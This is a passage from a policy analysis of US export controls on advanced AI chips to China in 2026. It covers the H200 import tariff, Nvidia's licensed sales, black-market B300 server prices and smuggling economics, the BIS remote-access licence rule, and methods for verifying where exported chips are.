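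The government's best reply is that the tariff is legally an import duty, not an export tax, and Fritz accepts that the legal form differs. The importer owes the duty when the chip arrives, before anyone exports it, and the Constitution allows duties on imports. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court also held that Section 232 allows charges as well as quotas, which let the president impose licence fees on imported oil. The objection based on the ban on fees for export licence applications is also easier to answer, because the tariff applies to the goods and customs officers collect it separately from the application.

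Critics can reply by citing *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), in which a cheese maker argued that a federal tax could not apply to cheese made for export. The Supreme Court upheld the tax because it applied equally to cheese sold at home. The H200 tariff, by contrast, exempts most domestic uses. A court that considered the effect of those exemptions could decide that the government was taxing the chips because they were being exported.

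The detour also weakens the government's defence that chips shipped directly from Taiwan are not exports from an American state, because the new rule requires H200s to leave from one.

The national-security reasoning is harder to defend. The proclamation describes dependence on foreign chips as the threat, but a chip that stays for a few days of testing does not make American data centres more dependent on Taiwan. It enters the country only because another part of the government requires it to. The administration could argue that the tariff encourages companies to make chips in the United States, since a chip made there would owe no import duty. Fritz regards that incentive as real but secondary, and doubts it is strong enough to change investments that last for decades.

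The tariff would be easier to challenge in court than the 15% share, because an importer could sue over a published proclamation and seek a refund. But Nvidia needs further licences from the same administration, and it welcomed the arrangement as "a thoughtful balance". Fritz thinks the courts may never rule on the constitutional question. He also thinks the government could use the same combination for medicines or critical minerals, by requiring American testing before companies sell them abroad.

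### Sales from February to November 2026

In February 2026 the US government granted the first licence, which allowed Nvidia to ship small quantities of H200s to particular Chinese customers. Nvidia reported that month that it had not yet earned any revenue from the programme and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

Kessler said deliveries had begun by mid-July, but only in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia (2026) reported that Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or less than $890 million. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, received their first H200s in August.

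Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. It had included no such sales in its forecast for the quarter. These sales made up about 2.2% of the company's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter.

At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. That number is plausible given the deliveries described in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. The 80,000 chips would have about a sixth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025.

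On the same call Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Caixin saw a more cautious attitude to China under the new management. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national-security dynamics "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A simpler possible explanation is that Beijing was not letting in the chips that had already arrived in Hong Kong.

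### Beijing's import restrictions

China's government has treated the H200 much as it treated the H20. It first blocked imports at customs, but by August it was letting some companies bring in limited quantities with individual approval. Most of the licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland, in Hong Kong. Beijing again aimed to reduce dependence on American technology, while the small approvals gave internet companies some of the computing power they lacked.

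By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Together they would have nearly as much computing capacity as all the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Hong Kong could not supply enough power to run them. At about 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, they would need 750 megawatts before cooling.

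The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times the most that Nvidia's reported Hopper sales to China could have totaled from late April to late October. Nvidia may not have recorded the sales because the buyers had not yet accepted the chips. If so, it apparently did not expect them to accept the chips soon, since it left such sales out of its next forecast. Or the anonymous sources may have counted chips that customers had ordered but not received.

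The volume cap is another reason for caution. Exporters could ship 600,000 H200s to Hong Kong and another 80,000 to mainland buyers only if American customers had already received at least 1.36 million. The cap also covers exports to Hong Kong because BIS has treated the territory as part of China for export licences since 2020.

This treatment of Hong Kong may also explain why Kessler reported deliveries in July while the press described the first arrivals in August. Under American rules, a chip's export is complete when it reaches a warehouse in Hong Kong, but the chip must still clear Chinese customs before a company in Shenzhen or Beijing can receive it.

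### How much duty the government may have collected

Neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have published a figure for the duty. Nvidia includes tariffs in its cost of revenue, along with manufacturing, memory and shipping, so the duty is hard to separate out. A $600 million charge would have lowered Nvidia's gross margin by about half a percentage point in the quarter to 25 October. The margin fell by 0.2 points, but it depends on so many other costs that the change is weak evidence of the duty's size.

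The amount of duty depends on how customs officers valued the chips and on whether the stockpile in Hong Kong exists. Lawful H200s in Hong Kong must have passed through the United States, so their importers would have owed the duty even though no mainland customer could use them.

| Chips | Duty if the customs value is the full sale price | Duty if the customs value is a quarter of the sale price |
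|---|---|---|
| Sales in the quarter to 26 July (under $890 million) | under $223 million | under $56 million |
| Sales in the quarter to 25 October ($2.4 billion) | $600 million | $150 million |
| 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, if none are in the reported sales | $4.5 billion | about $1.1 billion |

The sales figures could be somewhat too high, because Kress referred to licensed Hopper products, which could include H20s. The tariff doesn't apply to the H20, which is outside its ranges. Some importers may also have paid duty in a different quarter than the one when Nvidia recorded the sale.

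Even $150 million would be far more than the $9 million that 15% of Nvidia's licensed H20 sales would have produced. The Hong Kong chips could bring the total into the billions, but their number and value are so uncertain that a few hundred million dollars is the more cautious estimate.

### Why the sales say little about the tariff

The number of H200s that Chinese companies buy is a poor measure of whether the 25% tariff discourages them, because Beijing has largely decided how many they can buy. Suppose they would buy 300,000 chips at $30,000 each, or 200,000 if the tariff raised the price to $37,500. If Beijing approves only 80,000, they buy 80,000 at either price. The tariff then affects how much money Nvidia, its customers and the US Treasury each have, but not how many chips reach China.

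Actual demand is unknown, but it probably exceeded the quantity Beijing approved. Reuters reported that technology companies wanted the chips while the government was withholding permission. If demand did exceed approvals, a 10% tariff might have produced the same number of deliveries as a 25% one and left more of the money with Nvidia or its customers.

The $2.4 billion in sales shows that the tariff did not stop trade altogether. It is unclear who bore the cost, because neither Nvidia nor its customers have published prices before and after duty. Nvidia had more reason to pass the tariff on than it did with its unsold H20s, since customers short of computing power might accept a higher price. But competition from Huawei and Beijing's pressure on buyers would limit how much it could pass on.

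For the same reason, the case is a poor test of whether taxed legal sales can replace smuggling. A company that could not get an import permit still had a motive to use a smuggler, even if it was willing to pay the duty. A few months of unrestricted Chinese imports under the same American rules would be a much better test, especially if researchers could compare legal H200 prices with smugglers' prices.

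## The 2026 crackdown and black-market prices

Few Chinese companies could get a licensed H200 in 2026, and smuggled servers became much more expensive. Dealers' asking price for a server with eight B300s rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April 2026 and more than 17 million by October. Much of the increase came after arrests in the United States and new investigations in Asia, so tighter enforcement probably explains part of it. But Chinese demand for computing also grew, Beijing held up legal imports, and many of the quotes came from middlemen who had nothing to sell.

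### Prices of smuggled servers

The table converts yuan at 6.83 to the dollar, the rate on 30 April 2026. The last column is the smuggling premium, the percentage by which the black-market price exceeds the normal American price.

| Date | Price of an eight-GPU B300 server in China | In dollars | Normal US price | Smuggling premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | $590,000 | $500,000 | 17% |
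| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | $1.02 million | $550,000 | 86% |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | $1.17 million | $550,000 | 113% |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | $2.20 million | $550,000 | 300% |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | $2.49 million | $550,000 | 350% |
| 9 November 2026 | – | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 410% |
| 26 November 2026 | – | up to $3.4 million | $550,000 | up to 520% |
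| Early December 2026 | – | $3 million | $550,000 | 445% |

Four anonymous industry sources gave Reuters the prices for late 2025 and April, according to *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). The Financial Times got the 8 million yuan figure from chip traders. Some accounts date it to July, but Chinese media were already repeating it on 26 June, in 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). The September and October price quotes come from *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), which still put the American price at about $550,000. The table assumes that this price did not change afterwards.

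The figures for November come from *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). The December price comes from a South China Morning Post report summarised in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

The premium in late 2025 was small, at roughly 13% to 17%. The server sold for 4 million yuan in China when it cost about $500,000 in the United States. That is a 13% premium at the exchange rate of the time, 7.1 yuan to the dollar, and 17% at the later rate, when the yuan was stronger. Using the later American price of $550,000 gives only 6%, which is too low because the server was cheaper in late 2025. A smuggler therefore had between $63,000 and $86,000 per server to cover freight, front companies, middlemen and any goods that officials seized. Smuggling must have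 been fairly easy for anyone to make money on that margin.

The Financial Times used a lower American price, about $400,000 according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. At that price, the premium would be 46% in late 2025 and 193% in June 2026. The 2025 figure is close to the 50% that dealers charged for B200 servers in the middle of that year. The two American prices may be for servers with different memory, networking parts or support contracts. The choice between them changes the size of the premium, but the black-market price doubled in about six months either way.

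Other Nvidia hardware became more expensive too.

| Hardware | Earlier price | Later price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU H200 server | about $250,000 (March 2025) | about $330,000 (January 2026) | 32% |
| A100 server | about 200,000 yuan (late 2025) | up to 600,000 yuan (mid-2026) | up to 200% |
| RTX 6000 Pro workstation card | about 50,000 yuan (start of 2026) | up to 130,000 yuan (mid-2026) | up to 160% |

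In January, an H200 server cost 50% more than Nvidia's list price for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. That implies a list price of about $220,000. Dealers were already charging this premium two months before prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. Chinese customs officers had begun blocking legal H200s, and companies with urgent work were asking resellers for smuggled ones.

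The A100 figures are from Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which relays the Financial Times. A chip from 2020 would normally have lost value. Even at 600,000 yuan, or about $88,000, an A100 server was a relatively cheap source of processing speed. If it held eight GPUs, it cost about $35,000 per H100e, compared with about $64,000 for a B300 server at 8 million yuan. But A100s need more electricity and floor space than B300s for the same work, and have less memory per chip.

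### Rental rates

Companies that could not afford a server, or did not want to own one, could rent. Pan and colleagues found that in April a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $27,800 ($4.76 an hour for each GPU). At that rent, an owner who had paid 7 million yuan for the server would need 37 months to recover the price, not counting electricity.

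Renting AI chips used to be cheaper in China than in the United States because smugglers brought in so many. By mid-2026, a Financial Times survey found that Chinese rates matched or exceeded American ones. Rental rates are useful evidence because they don't depend on dealers' asking prices for smuggled servers. Data-centre operators have to attract customers who can compare offers.

Rents also changed after BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, which made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10% by early December, while those in the United States fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. A worldwide change in demand would have moved both in the same direction, so the rule is a likely cause of the difference.

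### How seizures raise the price

Suppose a smuggler pays C for each server and loses a share s of them to seizures. The servers that arrive have to pay for the ones that do not. If P is the selling price, the smuggler breaks even when P × (1 − s) = C, or

P = C ÷ (1 − s)

If a server costs $550,000, a smuggler who loses 5% of shipments has to charge about $579,000 to break even. One who loses 25% has to charge about $733,000, which is 27% more. The price rises faster as losses grow. An increase in losses from 25% to 50% raises the price by another 50%, because the smuggler then has to cover the cost of all the servers by selling half of them.

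A smuggler also has to pay for freight and middlemen, and will want something for the risk of prison. With K for the first and R for the second, both per server shipped, the formula becomes

P = (C + K + R) ÷ (1 − s)

The larger the operation, the less a smuggler needs to add to the cost of each server to cover the risk. A broker who wants $1 million to accept a given chance of prison could add $10,000 to the cost of each of 100 servers, but would have to add $100,000 to each of ten. Long prison sentences may therefore drive out small smugglers more effectively than large ones, unless large operations are much easier to detect.

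Seizures alone would have to be very common to explain the April price. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a server rose by 75% in China and 10% in America. If smugglers had been losing 5% of shipments before the rise, and their other costs rose in line with the American price, they would have to be losing about 40% by April. There is no public evidence that officials were seizing so many, so a combination of seizures and other factors is more plausible. At a loss rate of 25%, a smuggler selling at $1.02 million would take in about $769,000 per server shipped. After paying $550,000 for the server, the smuggler would have $219,000 left for freight, middlemen, risk and profit.

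The formula gives the lowest price at which smuggling pays, but the market price can be much higher when servers are scarce. Arrests can make servers scarce even if none are seized. If server makers start refusing suspicious customers, or a frightened owner closes a front company, smugglers have fewer servers to sell. Dealers can then raise the price until enough buyers drop out. The higher price would normally attract new smugglers, but they also need a supplier who will sell to them.

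This appears to have happened in the spring. Besides the Super Micro charges in March, authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia opened investigations that closed some of the routes traders had used, according to Tom's Hardware. The arrest of Super Micro's co-founder probably accelerated a price increase that had already begun. Reuters' sources said that prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply once the black market came under pressure. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) therefore overstates the arrest's effect by tracing the increase directly to it.

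### What the price implies about quantity

Washington wants fewer chips to reach China, and a higher price is only indirect evidence of that. How much sales fall when the price rises depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage change in sales for each 1% increase in price. If it is constant, and nothing else about demand changes, then

new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

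An increase from 4 million to 7 million yuan multiplies the price by 1.75. At a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, typical of a product that buyers cannot easily replace, unit sales fall to 1.75^−0.5, or 76%, of their old level. At −1.5, which would fit a product with good substitutes, they fall to 43%.

| Price increase, with demand unchanged | Sales at an elasticity of −0.5 | Sales at an elasticity of −1.5 |
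|---|---|---|
| 4 million to 7 million yuan | 24% lower | 57% lower |
| 4 million to 17 million yuan | 51% lower | 89% lower |

Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025. If the first row had applied to all of them, the annual number would have dropped to between 121,000 and 212,000.

The true elasticity is unknown, but in the spring it was probably closer to −0.5, because buyers with no good alternative will pay a lot more before giving up. Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR in March as an alternative for running finished models, but its output was limited and its software was well behind Nvidia's. Demand may become more elastic as Chinese chips become easier to get. 方 notes a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips.

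At an elasticity of −0.5, the smugglers who remain in business sell 24% fewer servers at a price 75% higher, so their combined revenue rises by about a third. At −1.5, it falls by about a quarter. A crackdown can therefore reduce the number of chips reaching China and still increase the money available for bribes and new front companies.

Demand clearly did not stay the same in 2026, as the estimate assumes. If Chinese companies had wanted 32% more servers at every price, that growth alone would have cancelled the 24% fall, and smugglers would have sold as many at 7 million yuan as they had at 4 million. At the higher elasticity, demand would have had to grow by 132% to cancel the fall. Growth of a third in a few months is easy to believe, so the April price is compatible with no fall in smuggling. Traders' accounts of disappearing supply make a fall more likely, but they do not show how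 large it was.

### Demand, memory and Chinese customs

Chinese AI companies had strong reason to want more chips. The developers MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba's Qwen team, reported that the number of tokens their models processed rose as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and February or March 2026. Their need for hardware would have grown less than that, since they could make fuller use of existing servers, improve their software or rent computing power abroad. The price would still likely have risen somewhat without any arrests.

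Demand was also strong outside China. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported that renting a B200 at short notice cost 28% more in November than in May, according to Silicon Data, which tracks rental prices. Rates on one-year contracts rose by 22%. If the value of a server had risen by the full 28%, the June price of 8 million yuan would have reached about 10.2 million by autumn, but dealers were asking 17 million in October. Worldwide demand would then explain about a quarter of the increase since June, and conditions in China would explain most of it.

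The price of old chips also suggests a shortage particular to China. Silicon Data found that B200 rents had risen much more than H100 and A100 rents, so customers elsewhere were mainly competing for newer hardware. In China, the price of an A100 server had tripled by mid-2026. Higher smuggling costs cannot directly explain this increase for servers already in the country, because their owners had no shipment at risk. More likely, buyers who could not find or afford better chips were bidding for older ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two sets of figures cover different periods and one tracks rents while the other tracks sale prices.

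Higher memory prices explain much less of the increase. AI servers use a lot of memory, and a worldwide shortage made it more expensive. But between late 2025 and April, the price of a complete B300 server rose by only $50,000 in the US, compared with about $440,000 in China. Even if memory caused the whole US increase, it would account for about 11% of the Chinese one. Memory prices may also have had an indirect effect by making Chinese AI hardware more expensive. One trader told the Financial Times that higher component costs had made it harder to move away from Nvidia.

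Beijing's restrictions on the H200 probably matter more. Reuters' sources listed uncertainty about that chip as one reason B300 prices rose, since a company that could not import H200s legally might look for smuggled B300s instead. Chinese customs officers can also stop smuggled goods, and closer inspections made the black-market supply of H200s uneven in January. A smuggler loses as much when a server is seized in Shenzhen as when one is seized in Atlanta, so the s in the break-even formula includes seizures in both countries.

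If the import block had been the main cause, prices should have eased when it loosened. Nvidia sent some chips to China under tight conditions in late summer (Fadilpasic 2026, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*), and its sales grew in the autumn. But B300 quotes roughly doubled between June and October. This is some evidence against the import block as the main cause, though the deliveries may have been too small to lower prices, and buyers who want a B300 for its speed and memory may not accept an H200.

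American enforcement therefore probably explains part of the rise between late 2025 and April, when arrests, route closures and higher prices came close together. The increase from 8 million yuan in June to 15 million in September was much larger and is harder to link to a particular arrest or rule. Speculation may have contributed, because by late summer many people new to the trade were trying to buy B300s to resell.

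### How reliable the quotes are

Caijing followed one of these people, a professional dealer called Zhou Zijie. He flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen in August after hearing that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock there. On his third day he learned that the servers' owners were staying at a hotel in the west of the city. He found 40 or 50 people in the lobby and on the street outside, all middlemen like him. After more than two hours, three of the owners' employees arrived with beer and snacks. Two months later Zhou had not completed a sale.

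Others in the trade had run restaurants or beauty salons, sold gold or mined bitcoin. Many knew little about servers, and some lost money to fraud. Sellers use middlemen partly for protection, because they cannot easily tell a real customer from a competitor or someone who might report them.

In such a market, a price can circulate widely without anyone paying it. Fifty middlemen looking for the same ten servers can make demand seem far larger than it is, and each may add a margin to the price he has heard. A seller with no stock loses nothing by asking for 17 million yuan. The highest quotes are therefore weaker evidence than the April price, for which Reuters had four sources. Caijing reported a range of 5.5 million to 7 million yuan for the same month, and the lower end would put the April premium at 46% instead of 86%.

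Reports from late November and early December also disagree about whether B300 servers were available in China. Ferreira described them as openly for sale there at five to six times the American price. A few days later, resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that the B300 had sold out and that customers who needed a server immediately had to take an H200, H100 or A100. Both accounts could be true if a few dealers still had stock, but then $3 million may be the asking price for a server that very few sellers could deliver.

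Rents provide a partial check on black-market prices. To recover $3 million for a server in three years, a buyer would have to earn about $14.30 an hour from each of its eight GPUs, even if they were all busy day and night. That is about twice the American rate of $7.19, at which recovering the price would take about six years. By then the chips would be badly out of date. No published Chinese rents are high enough to justify $3 million, so a data-centre operator paying that much would be taking a large risk. It might also face legal competition, because President Trump has suggested that Washington might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once newer chips are available.

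Some buyers might pay the black-market price anyway. An organisation on an American blacklist may be unable to rent computing power abroad, and one doing secret work may refuse to put its data on someone else's machines. The extreme prices may therefore reflect a few purchases by customers with unusual needs.

The American price is also an imperfect baseline. In November, Kress said that demand for Nvidia's chips far exceeded supply. At $7.19 an hour, a server bought for $550,000 would earn back its price in about 13 months before running costs, so many companies would have paid more than that. Part of the table's smuggling premium is therefore a scarcity premium, which a reseller in another country could also charge.

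### Prices after the November rule

A week before BIS announced its November rule, the B300 already cost $2.8 million, so the rule did not cause most of the year's increase. Traders may have expected the rule, and Nvidia was already limiting the share of Chinese customers that its cloud partners abroad could serve, Downing reported. Later quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million were 7% to 21% higher. The quotes are unreliable enough that a 7% difference could easily be noise.

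Outside China, the rule left some data centres with more chips than they could use. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, who runs the hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said the rule directly caused the surge. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Asian operators were also looking for American customers to rent their spare capacity.

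The rule thus widened the gap between prices inside and outside China, which made smuggling more profitable. If one of the surplus servers sells for about $550,000 and a buyer in Shenzhen really pays $3 million, a smuggler could lose four servers out of five and still recover the purchase price of all five. Many of the servers for sale were already in Asia, so American export officers could not stop them at a US port.

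## Licences for transit countries and checks on where chips are

Since 19 November 2026, BIS's interim final rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to five countries on the smuggling routes, and to supply any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS still has no routine way to confirm that a chip has stayed where its owner says it is, but Congress may soon require one through the annual defence bill.

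### The licence for five countries

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Sales to locally owned buyers there previously needed no licence, and prosecutors say the group in the Super Micro case used this gap. The seller now has to apply for a licence first, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions.

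Sending the chips on to China already required a licence, so the new requirement mainly gives BIS a chance to examine the buyer before the chips leave. Its usefulness depends on how far officials look beyond the paperwork. Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user of chips meant for China, and a smuggler could tell the same lie in a licence application.

According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence, as long as BIS gets monthly reports. The exemption lets large American cloud companies keep building there. Those companies have a lot to lose from breaking the rules, but being based in the United States doesn't guarantee that a company is honest, since Hao Global and Janford Realtor were both American.

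Smugglers can also change routes. Liaw allegedly asked for more than 1,000 servers through a company in Japan, and Japan is not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export system. The rule also leaves chip designers in restricted countries with fewer ways to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

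BIS skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The agency also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

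### The licence for supplying Chinese customers remotely

In January 2009, BIS advised that export controls did not cover the sale of computing time over a network, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import.

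The new rule closes this gap by regulating the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know a data centre will use it to supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator has to apply for a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

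"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the combined score of about 758 H100s, 333 B200s or 214 B300s (which would fit in 27 servers). At their theoretical 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would take 77 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, or about 190 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A Chinese company can therefore still train a sizeable model abroad without anyone needing a licence, but not one that takes tens of thousands of chips.

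An operator could try to stay under the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings, but the rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster explains. Customers can still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected companies. This would work badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but quite well for answering users' questions.

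Data centres that already supplied more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which for a cloud company could mean no new Nvidia chips.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. BIS considers them a smaller security threat. The exemption is hard to police because the same GPU can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and an outsider would need detailed usage records to notice.

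### Why buyers switch between smuggling and renting

Chinese developers need computing power more than they need to own a particular machine, so renting abroad becomes more attractive when smuggled servers become scarce or expensive.

At the American rate of $7.19 per GPU an hour in late November, an eight-GPU B300 server costs about $504,000 a year to rent. The black-market price was about $590,000 in late 2025, enough to rent a server for 14 months. April's price of $1.02 million would cover two years, and December's asking price of $3 million almost six. Rent also normally includes electricity and maintenance, which the owner of a smuggled server pays for separately. Rents were probably lower in late 2025, but the comparison shows how strongly cracking down only on smuggling would favour renting.

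ChinaTalk estimates that the computing capacity rented abroad was already more than twice that of all smuggled chips at the end of 2025. If enforcement had removed all the smuggled chips and their users had rented the same capacity abroad, those rentals would have grown by 44%.

Washington would still have gained something from that shift, because a provider can cut off a customer and keep records of its use, while a server in Shenzhen is permanently out of reach. Organisations on American blacklists would also struggle to rent. But if the aim is to limit Chinese AI developers' total computing power, moving them from one source to the other achieves little.

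Restricting rentals could also push users towards smuggled chips. If the November rule displaced a quarter of the rented capacity and all of those users turned to smugglers, they would want about 257,000 H100e, more than half of what ChinaTalk estimates smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025. Smugglers probably could not supply that much quickly, so the likelier results are higher prices, greater use of Chinese chips and attempts to keep renting below the threshold. Keeping all existing rentals below the threshold would mean spreading them across about 1,350 unconnected data centres.

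### Records, inspections and returned chips

Both licences depend on statements about where chips are and who uses them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examined ten methods for checking such statements, all of which governments and companies could introduce within about a year. They rated how reliably each method would detect violations by state-linked buyers, companies using fronts, and professional brokers. The ratings are their judgement, as nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers on a large scale. The table covers the main methods.

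| Method | What it can establish | Effectiveness rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export records | Whether buyer, quantity and route match the licence | Low | Forged documents |
| On-site inspection | Whether working chips with the right serial numbers are there that day | High | Expensive and needs many staff |
| Video inspection | The same, without travel | Medium | Staged scenes or AI-generated video |
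| Random return requests | Whether the selected chips are in the country | High | Needs a register of chips and trained embassy staff |
| Response timing | How far a running chip can be from a known server | High | Does not work during shipping or storage |
| Stricter customer checks | Who owns and controls the buyer before the sale | Medium | Incomplete company data |
| Audits of cloud providers | How much computing power each customer receives | Medium | Customers can use several providers |

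Inspectors need an accurate list of what should be on site to notice what is missing. BIS has records of what companies exported, but most buyers do not have to tell it what they still hold. To catch dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald also recommend checking the identity of everyone who guides the visit, looking for tampered labels and confirming that the machines work.

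A cheaper method is to ask the owner to send in a few chips, chosen at random by serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, too little time to fetch them from China unnoticed. If a share f of the owner's chips is missing and BIS asks for n of them, the chance that every requested chip is still there is about

(1 − f)^n

If half the chips are missing, five requests have a 97% chance of revealing it. If a tenth are missing, it takes 29 requests to raise that chance above 95%.

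Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace about nine broken GPUs a year for every 2,000. This is true for large owners but less so for small ones, because the number of requests needed barely depends on how many chips the owner has. For an owner of 2,000 GPUs, 29 requests would be about three times the normal yearly replacements, compared with about two-thirds for an owner of 10,000. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending replacements, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

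### Timing a chip's response

Timing checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures the time until the reply arrives, then

greatest possible distance = response time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip there and back. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. Each chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that a different machine in Singapore cannot answer for it.

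A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little about where it is. A chip in Malaysia on a congested network might also take 30 milliseconds. An owner can add delay to hide a chip's location, but can't make it seem closer than the speed of light allows. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre could make a distant chip appear closer. This is a danger mainly if the system assumes normal internet delays. Even a signal travelling in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. Taking control of the trusted server or stealing a chip's key would be a more serious attack.

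The method also works only when the chip is installed and online, so it would not have caught the Super Micro servers on their way to China. But if the rules gave every buyer a deadline for connecting its chips, a missed deadline could prompt an inspection within weeks.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business took in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. The estimates leave out the cost of investigating suspicious results, which would probably be much higher.

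### Nvidia's software and records of cloud use

Engineers have built a basic version of the timing method for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, starting with Blackwell chips. Nvidia's monitoring software was at first optional, which limited its use against smuggling because a smuggler would decline to install it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

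That is a much stronger policy, and it covers companies in the same business as Megaspeed. But Nvidia would be checking its own customers, so the results would be more credible if BIS or an outside auditor could see them directly. The requirement also appears to leave out other foreign buyers, such as a property company or an appliance maker that orders its own servers.

A chip's location does not show who is renting it. To find that out, auditors can compare a cloud provider's bills with its records of which chips it assigned to which customers. When Avellar and Grunewald wrote their paper, BIS did not directly regulate cloud access, and they described these audits as a tool for possible future limits. The November rule created such a limit. It applies to the capacity a customer can use, not the total calculations over a month, so an auditor only has to multiply the number of chips by their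 TPP. For example, 200 B300s have a total TPP of 11.2 million, which is under the limit, and 220 have 12.3 million, which is over it.

The exemption for recommender systems is harder to check. Avellar and Grunewald gave a low rating to comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, because a front company can choose a plausible business. A real shopping site is even harder to check, because it needs a recommender system and may also be training other models.

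### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

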